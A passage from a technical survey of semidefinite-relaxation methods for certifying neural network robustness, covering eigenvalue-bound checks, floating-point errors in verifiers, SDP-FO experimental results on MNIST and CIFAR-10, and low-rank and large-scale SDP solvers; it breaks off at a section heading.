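The result is usually too loose, however. At the optimum of the earlier one-neuron example, A = ½wwᵀ with w = (1, 1, −2). Its lowest eigenvalue is 0, but the row sums give a lower bound of only −1. Even if we raise each κᵢ by just what its own row requires, the certified bound rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the value SDP-FO started from. Rescaling the rows and columns can help on other matrices, and a 2026 verifier relies on a scaled version of this test.

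| Final check | What it guarantees | Time | Memory | Covers rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Lanczos, k steps | Nothing | k products | Nk | No |
| Lanczos with a random-start limit | A valid bound, with a stated probability | k products | Nk | No |
| Full eigendecomposition | A valid bound, apart from rounding | N³ | N² | No |
| Cholesky with Rump's margin | A valid bound | N³ | N² or less | Yes |
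| Jansson and colleagues' bound | A valid bound | N³ | N² | Yes |
| Row sums | A valid but loose bound | One product | N | Only with directed rounding |

The Lanczos times leave out the work of keeping the vectors perpendicular, which grows as Nk².

### Rounding in the network itself

Even a rigorous bound applies to a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after nearly every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) identifies precision and the order of operations as the two main difficulties. For example, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right in double precision can give 0 instead of 1, because the first sum rounds away the 1. *TAO* (2025) notes that deployed systems may give different results from run to run, because the software can combine operations or schedule them differently.

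In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used these errors to attack MIPVerify, a verifier that is exact in principle but relies on a floating-point solver. They took 32 verified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and darkened each one until MIPVerify could only just verify it. They then made random changes of about 10⁻⁷ near the worst permitted input to search for an image that the running network misclassified.

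With five implementations of the same convolution, this made 320 cases, and they found a counterexample in 82. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Rounding errors are harder to exploit in looser verifiers. CROWN verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its relaxation gap was much larger than the rounding errors. The relaxation gap also gives SDP-FO some protection on ordinary networks. The hardest case that Jia and Rinard exploited required overcoming a score difference of 0.0003, while the average gap on CNN-A-Mix is 0.60. But this protection isn't a guarantee, and it shrinks as the relaxation gets tighter.

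It also fails if an attacker can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one class has a constant score of 10⁻⁷ and the other should score zero throughout the input region. CROWN certified it, yet rounding errors pushed the second score above the first in all five implementations. Multiplying both scores by 10⁷ makes them look normal and enlarges the error by the same factor. So neither a more accurate eigenvalue nor a fixed safety margin, such as verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming 0.09999, gives any assurance.

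A sound margin must come from an analysis of the deployed code. If rounding can raise the computed φ by at most η anywhere in the region, a bound of −η or less is enough. Some bound-propagation tools include such an analysis, rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, but the analysis holds only for particular ways of computing each layer. Jia and Rinard recommend documenting which implementations a sound verifier covers. They also suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, coarse enough that rounding to the nearest multiple removes the errors.

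### A checklist for a claimed certificate

1. The multipliers are available, and those for inequality constraints are non-negative. Anyone can then recompute the bound without repeating the run.
2. The activation limits hold for the whole input region, preferably with outward rounding.
3. The bound uses more than a plain Lanczos estimate of λ_min. In jax_verify, `dual_fun` uses 30 Lanczos iterations unless the user sets `exact=True`.
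4. The final check ran in double precision, ideally with a proved allowance for rounding.
5. If the guarantee is probabilistic, the report gives the failure probability for the whole test set, and the check used a new random vector.
6. Every wrong class has a bound at or below zero, whether from separate problems or a merged one.
7. No attack reaches a value of φ above the claimed bound. If one does, there is an error somewhere, even when both numbers are negative.
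8. The claim specifies the software and hardware it covers, or says that it applies only to the network in real arithmetic.

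## What SDP-FO certified, how long it took and what limited it

In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues tested SDP-FO on classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on one network that generates images. The largest network had about 20,000 activations, compared with little more than 1,000 for the networks in the 2018 interior-point experiments. They used an exact eigendecomposition to compute every final bound, so the bounds are valid apart from rounding.

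### The networks

Five of the classifiers are fully connected networks (MLPs) from two earlier papers, with around 1,000 activations each. The others use two convolutional architectures. CNN-A has two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 neurons, with about 200,000 weights and 10,000 activations in total. CNN-B has more filters and a layer of 250 neurons, with about 2 million weights and 20,000 activations.

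The ending of each name gives the type of training:

- Nor: unaltered images only.
- Adv: images altered by a PGD attack.
- Mix: both, with equal weight.
- 4: a stronger attack during training than in the test (ε = 4.4/255 against 2/255, where 1/255 is one step of pixel brightness).

The other convolutional networks were trained at an ε equal to or slightly above the one used to test them. All the classifiers are verification-agnostic except MLP-SDP and MLP-LP, which were trained with a certificate.

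The table gives percentages of the same 500 test images. The LP column is the triangle relaxation.

| Network | ε | Correct, unaltered | PGD bound | SDP-FO | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP-SDP | 0.1 | 97.6 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 39.5 |
| MNIST, MLP-LP | 0.1 | 92.8 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 79.4 |
| MNIST, MLP-Adv | 0.1 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 |
| MNIST, MLP-Adv-B | 0.1 | 96.8 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 33.2 |
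| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 0.1 | 99.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| MNIST, MLP-Nor | 0.05 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 2/255 | 67.8 | 55.6 | 47.8 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 2/255 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 2/255 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |

SDP-FO made the largest difference on MNIST CNN-A-Adv. The LP and the attack together placed the robust share between 0.4% and 95.2%, leaving about 95% of the images undecided, and SDP-FO raised the lower bound to 87.8%. The SDP added less than one point on MLP-LP, where training had already made the LP tight. With 500 images, the sampling error on a percentage near 40 is about two points.

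Stronger attacks widened the gap. On an MNIST CNN-A-Adv trained and tested at ε = 0.3, 80.0% of images survived PGD and SDP-FO verified 43.4%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 30.6% and 18.0% for CNN-A-Adv, and 26.4% and 9.0% for CNN-A-Mix. The appendix with these results needs some caution because it lists the SDP-FO sample as the first 100 test images, which would give only whole percentages, not 43.4%. Its CNN-A-Adv row at 2/255 also repeats the CNN-A-Mix figures of 39.6% and 5.8%, probably through a copying error.

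### A stronger linear baseline

How much the SDP gained depends on how well the LP was set up. *Beta-CROWN*, a 2021 paper on a competing verifier, reran the LP on the same CIFAR-10 networks with activation limits from CROWN, using the first 200 test images. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) found much higher figures:

| Network | SDP-FO | LP, 2020 | LP with CROWN limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Mix | 39.6 | 5.8 | 24.0 |
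| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 47.8 | 26.8 | 38.5 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 32.8 | 2.2 | 21.5 |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 46.0 | 20.4 | 45.0 |

The samples differ, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the SDP's lead shrinks from 34 points to about 16 on CNN-A-Mix and nearly disappears on CNN-B-Adv-4. SDP-FO improved verified accuracy from 6% to 40% over the baseline in the 2020 paper, but a user choosing between the two relaxations can expect a smaller difference. The SDP kept a large lead on the MNIST network at ε = 0.3, where the LP verified 14% even with the tightest limits tried.

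It may seem odd that an LP could match an SDP at all. But as Raghunathan and colleagues pointed out, the triangle is the tighter of the two for a single neuron in isolation. Take z = ReLU(x) with x between l and u, where l < 0 < u, and suppose the relaxed value of x is 0. The largest z that each relaxation allows is

triangle: −lu/(u − l),  SDP: ½√(−lu).

The triangle and SDP bounds are equal when l = −u. For l = −1 and u = 3, the SDP bound is looser, at 0.87 compared with 0.75 for the triangle. The SDP compensates by linking neurons to one another, and which effect is larger varies from network to network.

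### Hours per image

On a single P100, a data-centre graphics card from 2016, the longest runs took about 15 minutes per MLP instance and 3 hours per CNN instance. The paper does not define an instance. It is probably one image paired with one wrong class, because a verification instance in jax_verify holds a single Lagrangian and therefore a single φ. Each image would then take nine times as long as if an instance covered the whole image. *Beta-CROWN* uses the same interpretation and gives a total of 5,400 GPU hours for 200 images, which is 200 images × 9 wrong classes × 3 hours.

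An MLP image can therefore take up to 2¼ hours, and a CNN image up to 27 hours, before the exact eigenvalue checks. Running all 500 images to the limit would occupy one card for about a year and a half. Actual use is lower, because most instances finish early and there are simple ways to avoid work:

- Skip every image that the network misclassifies or that PGD breaks. For CNN-A-Mix, this removes 47% of them.
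- Start with the wrong class that PGD brought closest to winning. If its bound stays positive, the other eight cannot rescue the image.
- Stop a run once its bound is safely below zero.

Combining the incorrect classes into one problem, as Boyer and colleagues did for an interior-point solver, could save more. Their specification multiplies class scores by selection variables, so it is quadratic and fits the SDP-FO Lagrangian. It is not known whether the combined bound would be as tight after the same number of steps.

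Stopping SDP-FO early has limited value because, although every step gives a valid bound, the bound is usually poor for the first few thousand steps. In *Beta-CROWN*'s test on the MNIST network at ε = 0.3, SDP-FO's bounds during the first three minutes were too loose to fit on the plot. For the wrong class that the network ranked second, the final bound took an average of 178 minutes, close to the maximum time.

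For small networks, SDP-FO offers little speed advantage. MOSEK took about 25 minutes per MLP problem on a four-core processor, while SDP-FO took up to 15 minutes on a graphics card. The benefit of SDP-FO is that it can handle larger networks that were previously intractable.

### A generative network with a quadratic specification

Classifier scores give a linear φ, which an LP can also handle. To test a quadratic φ, Dathathri and colleagues used a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST. An autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation σ for each entry of the code.

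The test asks whether a small change to the code can ruin the picture. Let s be the original image and D(z) the image that the decoder produces from code z. Each entry of z may move by at most ασ from its mean, and

φ = ‖s − D(z)‖² − 40.97,

where the first term is the sum of squared differences over all 784 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an error of 40.97 corresponds to every pixel being wrong by about 0.23. The number is the median squared distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit. For half of the images, then, some other digit lies within the permitted error, so passing the test does not guarantee that the decoded picture still shows the right digit.

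The decoder has about 10,000 activations, and each run took under 7 hours on one P100 GPU. There are no wrong classes to check separately, so each image needs one run per value of α. Over 100 images, the share that SDP-FO verified stayed close to the PGD bound up to α = 0.1. SDP-FO verified half of the images at about α = 0.5, while interval arithmetic verified half at about 0.01, a radius 50 times smaller.

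Part of this factor comes from how interval arithmetic handles the squared error. It finds a range for each output pixel, takes the worst value in each range, and adds up the squares, as if one code could make every pixel as wrong as possible at the same time. SDP-FO accounts for the fact that the pixels all depend on the same few code entries. The experiment is good evidence that SDP-FO handles quadratic specifications well. However, interval arithmetic is the loosest common method and the paper has no stronger baseline for this task, so the evidence for the size of the advantage is weaker.

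### Separating the two gaps

When SDP-FO fails to verify an image that PGD also fails to break, the distance between the two bounds has three parts:

SDP-FO bound − PGD value = (SDP-FO bound − SDP optimum) + (SDP optimum − opt) + (opt − PGD value).

The first bracket is the optimisation gap, the second the relaxation gap, and the third the attack's shortfall. An ordinary run gives only their total, but on a small network an interior-point solver can compute the SDP optimum, which separates the first bracket from the other two.

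Dathathri and colleagues ran both MOSEK and SDP-FO on the same relaxation for each of ten random MNIST images on MLP-Adv. They paired each image with the wrong class that PGD brought closest to being predicted.

| Part | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SDP-FO bound − SDP optimum | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| SDP optimum − PGD value | 0.80 | 0.22 |

(The paper's formula for the optimisation gap subtracts in the opposite order, which would make the gap negative.) A perfect solver could have removed only 0.10 of the total of 0.90. The rest came from the relaxation or from PGD missing the worst input, and the experiment cannot separate those two.

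This pattern indicates that tightening the relaxation would help more than improving the optimiser. The easiest way to tighten it is to improve the activation limits l and u. These are inputs to the SDP, so a better solver cannot remove the relaxation gap that loose limits cause. By the single-neuron formula, the SDP allows z up to ½√(−lu) at x = 0, so doubling both limits doubles the error. Interval arithmetic widens the limits with every layer because it ignores dependencies between neurons.

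On MLP-Adv, which has three hidden layers, replacing interval limits with CROWN limits raised verified accuracy from 83.0% to 91.2%. This change alone closed about four fifths of the gap to the PGD bound of 93.4%. It needed no new constraints or changes to the solver.

According to the main text, the activation bounds in the main experiments came from CROWN, but according to the appendix they came from interval arithmetic. At least for MLP-Adv, the 91.0% in the main table is consistent only with CROWN bounds. The autoencoder's bounds came from interval arithmetic, so tighter bounds could probably improve its results.

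### What to change

The same reasoning applies to a user's own network.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| SDP-FO is well above MOSEK on a small network | Optimisation gap | More steps, a lower learning rate for γ |
| The bound is still falling at the last step | Optimisation gap | More steps, a later cut in the learning rate |
| The bound spikes repeatedly | Steps too large, or κ reduced too early | Lower rates, a weaker penalty on κ |
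| SDP-FO matches MOSEK, but PGD is far below | Relaxation gap or weak attack | CROWN limits, a stronger attack, extra constraints |
| The exact bound is well above the Lanczos bound | Eigenvalue error | More Lanczos iterations |

CROWN limits are worth trying first in nearly every case, because computing them takes far less time than running SDP-FO. If they barely change the bound, the original limits were not the problem.

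The next step is to try a stronger attack, which also takes little time and may show that the image cannot be verified. Running PGD with more restarts and more steps is enough for a first check. If its value rises from −1 to −0.1, most of the apparent relaxation gap was due to a weak attack, and a tighter relaxation could improve the bound only slightly.

Adding constraints is the most laborious option. Any valid quadratic inequality can be added to the Lagrangian with its own multiplier, including the product cuts that Boyer and colleagues used. But more multipliers make the optimisation harder, and the gain is uncertain. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that existing techniques based on cuts did not improve accuracy meaningfully. It proposes a series of SDPs whose relaxation gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Even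 a few rounds with SDP-FO would be slow, at 3 hours per CNN instance.

On a large network there is no MOSEK result to compare with, but doubling the number of steps can show whether a run was too short. If it was, the bound drops noticeably. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because a subgradient method can also stall far from the optimum. Training a narrower version of the same architecture, small enough for MOSEK, gives a second check on the learning rates, though they may behave differently at full size.

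### From 10,000 to 20,000 activations

SDP-FO's memory use would allow networks much larger than CNN-B, but its bounds became loose before memory became the limit. With adversarial training at 4.4/255, the gap between the PGD bound and SDP-FO's verified accuracy was about 9 points for CNN-A and 16 for CNN-B. CNN-B-Adv had a gap of 31 points, the largest in the main table. Of the CIFAR-10 networks in that table, it had the highest PGD bound but the lowest verified accuracy, so a user choosing by verified accuracy would have rejected the network that best resisted attacks.

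Dathathri and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, the gap grew further with network size. They conclude that larger networks need a better formulation or a better optimiser, without saying which. Their ten-image comparison suggests that the formulation is the problem, but it used MLP-Adv, which has only 1,134 activations, and there are good reasons not to extend the result to CNN-B.

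One limit is the eigenvalue repair, which multiplies a violation by ½(N + 1). The resulting loss stays below 0.1 only if the lowest eigenvalue is above about −0.00018 on MLP-Adv, −0.00002 on CNN-A and −0.00001 on CNN-B. The solver must therefore be roughly 18 times more accurate on CNN-B than on MLP-Adv for the same final precision. Yet CNN-B had the same maximum of 150,000 steps as the CIFAR-10 versions of CNN-A. *Beta-CROWN* also mentions that SDP-FO sometimes has trouble converging.

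Looser activation limits could produce the same pattern. Errors in the limits accumulate when a neuron sums its inputs, and each neuron in CNN-B's 250-neuron layer sums 8,192 inputs, compared with 2,048 in CNN-A's 100-neuron layer. The LP results partly support this explanation, since using CROWN limits raised the LP's result on CNN-B-Adv from 2.2% to 21.5%. Running SDP-FO on CNN-B with several sets of limits, and then with several times as many steps, would show which cause matters more.

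Later methods that combine bound propagation with a search over ReLU states verify more images than SDP-FO on most of these networks in seconds or minutes, which weakens the case for running SDP-FO.

### Training still matters

Some ordinary training choices make even a verification-agnostic network easier to verify. The clearest is the size of the attack during training. Raising it from 2.2/255 to 4.4/255 had these effects at a test ε of 2/255:

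| Network | Correct, unaltered | PGD bound | SDP-FO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Mix | 74.2 → 67.8 | 53.0 → 55.6 | 39.6 → 47.8 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 80.3 → 72.0 | 64.0 → 62.0 | 32.8 → 46.0 |

On CNN-B, SDP-FO verified 13 points more even though resistance to PGD fell slightly, so the network became easier to verify without becoming measurably more robust. Ordinary accuracy fell by 8 points. Dathathri and colleagues found that mixing unaltered images into the training improved ordinary accuracy but made networks harder to verify with every method they tried.

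A higher verified accuracy may reflect the training more than the verifier, so a fair comparison between two solvers has to use the same network weights. If a user controls the training and values the certificate more than a few points of accuracy, training against stronger attacks may help more than any change to the solver.

Nearly all the tested networks had some adversarial training. MLP-Nor, which has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, was the only classifier trained solely on unaltered images. At ε = 0.05, SDP-FO verified it on 28.0% of images, while PGD attacks failed on 46.6%. Most networks in use have had no adversarial training, so this one small network is the closest the experiments come to the typical case.

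### Questions from the reviewers

SDP-FO verified 85.2% of images on MLP-SDP, while the 2018 paper reported 80% for an interior-point solver. A NeurIPS reviewer questioned this result because the two methods solve the same relaxation, and a first-order solver should not beat an exact one. Dathathri and colleagues had suggested in their submission that the difference came from using different test images, but the reviewer thought 5 points was too large a gap for that.

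The doubt was reasonable, and the published figures allow a partial answer. Here are the results for the three networks that appear in both papers:

| Network | PGD bound, 2018 → 2020 | SDP, 2018 → 2020 | LP, 2018 → 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-SDP | 85 → 86.4 | 80 → 85.2 | 3 → 39.5 |
| MLP-LP | 82 → 81.2 | 80 → 80.2 | 78 → 79.4 |
| MLP-Adv | 91 → 93.4 | 82 → 91.0 | 0 → 26.6 |

The 2018 figures come from 1,000 random test images and the 2020 figures from 500. For MLP-Adv, the two figures differ by 9 points, and chance would explain only 2 to 4 of them. Most of the difference comes from the activation bounds. With interval bounds, which the 2018 work used, SDP-FO verified 83.0%, almost the same as the earlier 82%.

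That explanation fails for MLP-SDP, which has a single hidden layer. Interval arithmetic already gives exact bounds on the inputs to its ReLUs, so CROWN cannot improve them. The LP result on the same network also rose from 3% to 39.5%, and neither a new SDP solver nor a different sample could cause that. Something else in the setup must have changed, perhaps the allowed range of input pixels. The ten-image comparison with MOSEK is therefore better evidence about SDP-FO's accuracy than the 5-point lead in the main table.

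Another reviewer asked for running times, and the published paper includes the maximum times given above. A third wanted comparisons with other ways of computing upper bounds. According to the paper, the LP covers many of them, since several bound-propagation methods are special cases of it and cannot give tighter bounds when they use the same activation limits.

The main criticism was about novelty. The reviewer called the central proposition a reformulation and pointed out that research on first-order methods for SDPs went back to at least 2002 and that the submission cited none of the papers the reviewer listed. The published version includes a survey of this work. According to the meta-review of the paper by Dathathri and colleagues, the reviewers agreed to accept it.

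The same reviewer noted that the experiments included no other first-order SDP solver. The published version still has none. Its baselines are linear, mixed-integer, interior-point and interval methods. The results therefore show that a first-order method can verify networks of this size, but not that projected subgradient steps are the best choice. A spectral bundle method, for example, might need far fewer steps. Another candidate is the Lagrangian method in *scaling semidefinite relaxations*, a paper on the website of co-author Krishnamurthy Dvijotham. The method is derived from the 2018 SDP and solves a weakened version of it. According to the paper, it scales to networks two orders of magnitude larger than SDPs could handle before. A direct comparison would have shown how much accuracy the weakening loses and how much time it saves.

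## Low-rank and general-purpose large-scale solvers

SDP-FO saves memory by leaving out the matrix P. The main alternative stores P in compressed form. If P has rank r, it equals UUᵀ for some matrix U with N + 1 rows and r columns. Burer and Monteiro developed this low-rank factorisation for general SDPs in the early 2000s, and Chiu and Zhang applied it to neural network verification in 2023. For the MNIST classifier with 200 hidden neurons, P has about 486,000 distinct entries, while a U with ten columns has about 10,000.

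### One row of numbers per activation

In U, each activation has a row of r numbers instead of a single value. The first number stands for the activation, and the others are extra. The row for the constant 1 is (1, 0, …, 0). Each entry of P is the inner product of two rows, so P = UUᵀ. Any matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, so the solver doesn't have to enforce that condition.

Let x and z now be the rows for the input and output of one ReLU. The linear constraints apply to their first entries, and the quadratic constraint becomes

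z · (z − x) = 0.

Geometrically, z lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to x. With one column, this sphere is just the two points 0 and x, which gives the original problem. With two columns it is a circle, so z can also take values in between. Adding columns loosens the problem further, until at r = N + 1 it is the 2018 SDP:

opt = opt₁ ≤ opt₂ ≤ … ≤ optₙ = SDP optimum, with n = N + 1.

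Every r therefore gives a relaxation at least as tight as the SDP. But for small r the problem is nonconvex, so a local solver may stop at a point that is not the maximum, and the value there is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

A single neuron shows how extra columns help. Let z = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, and let φ = z − x/4. The maximum is ¾, at x = 1. But x = −1 is a local maximum with value ¼, because φ falls to 0 at x = 0 before it rises again. With two columns there is a way around the dip:

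| Row for x | Row for z | φ |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | ¼ |
| (0, 1) | (½, ½) | ½ |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | ¾ |

The constraint x² ≤ 1 now limits the length of the row for x, so the row can rotate from −1 to 1 without shrinking to zero, and φ increases throughout the rotation.

### Why the multipliers give a valid bound

Along with U, a nonlinear solver returns a multiplier for each constraint. Chiu and Zhang collect these in a slack matrix S. Apart from scaling, S is half of the SDP-FO matrix A = diag(κ) − M(λ), with every entry of κ except κ₀ set to zero. Their paper minimises the margin. In the maximising convention, their bound is

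opt ≤ b + R² · max(−λ_min(S), 0),

where b = c + ½κ₀ and R² is an upper limit on the trace of P.

To prove this, let v contain the number 1 and the network's activations for some permitted input. With non-negative multipliers on the inequalities, weak duality gives φ ≤ b − vᵀSv. The term vᵀSv is at least λ_min(S) times the squared length of v, which is at most R². This argument holds however the solver found the multipliers, so stopping at a poor local solution can make the bound loose but not false. Solvers sometimes return slightly negative multipliers for inequalities, so Chiu and Zhang first set those to zero.

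This is the SDP-FO eigenvalue repair with R² in place of N + 1. The paper assumes that R is large enough. Activation limits supply a safe value, which is 1 plus the largest possible square of each activation. (One theorem in the paper prints "max" where the proposition it relies on has "min". The proposition is the one to implement.)

Suppose the solver gets stuck at x = −1 in the example. At that point, multipliers of 1 for the ReLU equation and ⅛ for x² ≤ 1 give b = ¼ and λ_min(S) = −0.175. With R² = 3, the bound is ¼ + 3 × 0.175, or about 0.776. The bound is correct even though the solver found only ¼, and here it is close to the true maximum of ¾.

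At any point where the solver has converged, SU = 0 and φ equals b. If S also has no negative eigenvalue, b is an upper bound that U attains, so U solves the full SDP.

### Escaping with one more column

When S has a negative eigenvalue, its eigenvector ξ can be used to increase φ. Let u be the first column of U and ξ₀ the top entry of ξ. Because Su = 0, the vector ξ − ξ₀u gives the same negative value in the quadratic form, and its top entry is zero, as the format of U requires. Chiu and Zhang multiply this vector by a small step t and append it to U as a new column. After small corrections that restore the constraints, φ rises in proportion to t². The solver then restarts with r + 1 columns.

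In the example, ξ is about (0.61, 0.61, 0.52), and the new column is (0, 1.21, 0.52) times t. This column starts rotating x away from −1. The formula in the paper's main algorithm adds ξ₀u, but the proof subtracts it. Adding it here would give (0, 0, 0.52), which leads downhill.

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Run a PGD attack and use the resulting activations as the first column. Fill the other columns with small random numbers.
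2. Solve the problem with r columns, starting from r = 2.
3. Set negative inequality multipliers to zero, compute λ_min(S) and evaluate the bound.
4. If the eigenvalue is still too negative, append the escape column and return to step 2.

In the experiments, ten or fewer columns reduced the duality gap to 10⁻⁸, but a guarantee can require a number of columns proportional to √N, and counterexamples exist just below that threshold.

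The theory behind the restarts also assumes that no hidden neuron is at the corner of its ReLU. The row for each neuron's weighted sum Wx + b must have a non-zero first entry and at least one non-zero extra entry. Under this non-zero preactivation condition, each local solution has exactly one set of multipliers. Chiu and Zhang consider the condition mild and compare it to the assumption that allows ReLU networks to be trained by gradient descent.

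However, the second half of the condition fails in the important case where the relaxation is exact and the solution has rank one, because all the extra entries are zero. At x = 1 in the example, the multiplier for the ReLU equation can then be any number from 1 upwards, but S has a negative eigenvalue when the multiplier exceeds 1.5. A solver that returned a multiplier of 2 would find the right point but report a loose bound. The bound would still be valid, since weak duality doesn't need the condition.

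### Results on small networks

For step 2, Chiu and Zhang used knitro, a commercial interior-point solver. It works on the roughly Nr entries of U instead of the N² entries of P, which saves memory, but it is not a first-order method, and each step still involves a large linear system.

They tested two versions on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, using an Apple laptop. BM places no bounds on the hidden layers. BM-Full adds bounds computed by solving linear programs for each hidden neuron. LP-Full is the best triangle relaxation with those bounds. α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with a search over ReLU states, and won the field's annual competition in 2021 and 2022. It had 300 seconds per problem. For input regions that are balls, the table gives the number of images verified out of 1,000 correctly classified ones and the mean time per image.

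| Training | Radius | PGD bound | BM-Full | BM | α,β-CROWN | LP-Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 757 (28 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 392 (20 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| With an LP bound | 1.0 | 755 | 730 (218 s) | 708 (29 s) | 641 (10 s) | 411 (16 s) |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 916 | 911 (128 s) | 866 (21 s) | 797 (23 s) | 728 (8 s) |
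| Ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156 s) | 187 (30 s) | 124 (253 s) | 37 (19 s) |

BM-Full left only 12 images undecided on the adversarially trained network at radius 1.0. On the ordinary network at radius 0.7, the hidden-layer limits doubled the number of verified images.

BM-Full's advantage mostly disappears for box-shaped regions. On the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, BM-Full and α,β-CROWN each verified 791 images, but BM-Full took 87 seconds per image, compared with 2 for α,β-CROWN. At ε = 0.15, α,β-CROWN verified 535 images, compared with 484 for BM-Full. On the ordinary network at ε = 0.05, BM-Full verified 267 images, compared with 238 for α,β-CROWN, but took five times as long.

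The hidden-layer limits matter more in deeper networks. BM became loose with six hidden layers and was looser than LP-Full with nine, while BM-Full stayed tighter than LP-Full at every depth tested. This is another reason to keep the limits in deep networks of ordinary width, even though deleting them helped Ueda and colleagues with their narrow networks.

The method does not scale far beyond this size. In a 2025 comparison on nine networks, Chiu and colleagues ran BM-Full only on the smallest, an MNIST network without convolutions, because the other eight would have taken too long. They attribute this to a running time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons. On the smallest network, BM-Full took 0.3 hours per image and verified 53% of 200 images at radius 1.0, almost equal to the PGD bound of 54% and well above the next best verifier's 41%. The same paper introduced SDP-CROWN,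 which is faster but somewhat less tight.

### When the multipliers are not unique

The same factorisation can handle the tighter relaxation of Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, which also forbids negative entries in P. They solve it with Knitro and two columns. On random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the result matched the exact answer in 95% of cases.

Many of the new constraints are active at the same time, so the multipliers are not unique. A negative eigenvalue of S is then inconclusive, because another set of multipliers might give an S with none. The method therefore searches all multipliers consistent with the solution for the set that maximises λ_min(S). This search is a semidefinite problem as large as the original one and is solved with MOSEK. The factorised solve is faster, but the complete method still depends on an interior-point solver. In the paper's scaling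 test, MOSEK ran out of memory at about 140 neurons when it solved the tighter relaxation directly.

Zhang and colleagues want to prove that a particular U is optimal, which requires multipliers that match U. A verifier needs only a bound at or below zero, so it can drop that requirement. This leaves a dual problem like that of SDP-FO, with extra multipliers for the non-negativity constraints. A solver could start from the knitro multipliers. Every step would give a valid bound, though nobody seems to have tested how quickly the bounds would tighten.

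### General solvers that store the whole matrix

Many large-scale SDP solvers exist for other purposes, but there appear to be no published results for any of the general solvers below on large verification problems. Boyer and colleagues still used MOSEK in 2026 and mention faster general solvers only as future possibilities.

Any solver that returns multipliers can produce a certificate through the eigenvalue repair, but the tightness of the result depends on the solver's accuracy.

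Researchers often turn to the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) as SDPs grow because, according to *Fast and Certifiable Trajectory Optimization* (2024), each step takes a manageable amount of time and memory. One half of a step solves a linear system so that the constraints hold more closely. The other half replaces the current matrix with the nearest positive semidefinite one by computing all its eigenvalues and setting the negative ones to zero. The open-source solver SCS works roughly this way.

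ADMM steps are still demanding, though less so than interior-point steps. ADMM stores P, and the projection takes time proportional to n³. At 5 minutes per decomposition, as on CNN-A-Mix, 1,000 steps would take three and a half days for each wrong class. Splitting P by layer would reduce this considerably if no layer is very large.

SDPNAL+ also stores P but uses more information per step. It belongs to the augmented Lagrangian methods, which replace the constraints AX = b with two terms in the objective, one with multipliers and one with a penalty on the squared violation. In the minimising form, with C encoding −φ, the objective is

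⟨C, X⟩ + pᵀ(AX − b) + (β/2)‖AX − b‖².

The solver minimises the augmented Lagrangian over X, adds β(AX − b) to the multipliers p, and repeats. SDPNAL+ uses a version of Newton's method for each minimisation, which improves accuracy. It suits problems that have too many constraints for MOSEK but where X has only a few thousand rows, such as the relaxation with non-negative entries.

### Solvers that work with eigenvectors

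A spectral bundle method works on the same dual problem as SDP-FO but keeps k eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix Q. It approximates the dual objective by considering only matrices of the form QYQᵀ, where Y is a k×k positive semidefinite matrix. The solver then chooses the next multipliers by solving a small quadratic SDP that penalizes moving far from the best point so far. If the true objective falls enough at the new multipliers, the solver moves to them. Otherwise it stays at the best point and adds the new eigenvector to Q.

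Memory grows only as Nk, and every evaluation gives a valid bound if the eigenvalue is exact. Boyer and colleagues suggest a conic bundle method to speed up solving their merged problem for all classes.

Conditional gradient (Frank-Wolfe) methods build up P instead. Each step finds an eigenvector y for the lowest eigenvalue of the current gradient and mixes a multiple of yyᵀ into P. Every step can increase the rank by one, so storing P in factored form eventually takes a lot of memory too. SketchyCGAL avoids this by storing only the product of P with a thin random matrix, called a sketch, and reconstructing an approximate P from it at the end. Monteiro, Sujanani and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Low-Rank Augmented Lagrangian Method for Large-Scale Semidefinite Programming*, give its memory use as m + nr for m constraints and r sketch columns. They report that the reconstructed solution is often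 inaccurate, and that the error guarantee fails when r is below or barely above the rank of the true solution.

Poor reconstruction of P is less of a problem for verification because the certificate uses the multipliers, which SketchyCGAL stores in full, rather than P. The main obstacle is slow convergence. Each step also requires an extreme eigenvector, as in SDP-FO, so there is little reason to expect a large gain over that method.

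### HALLaR and the GPU solvers

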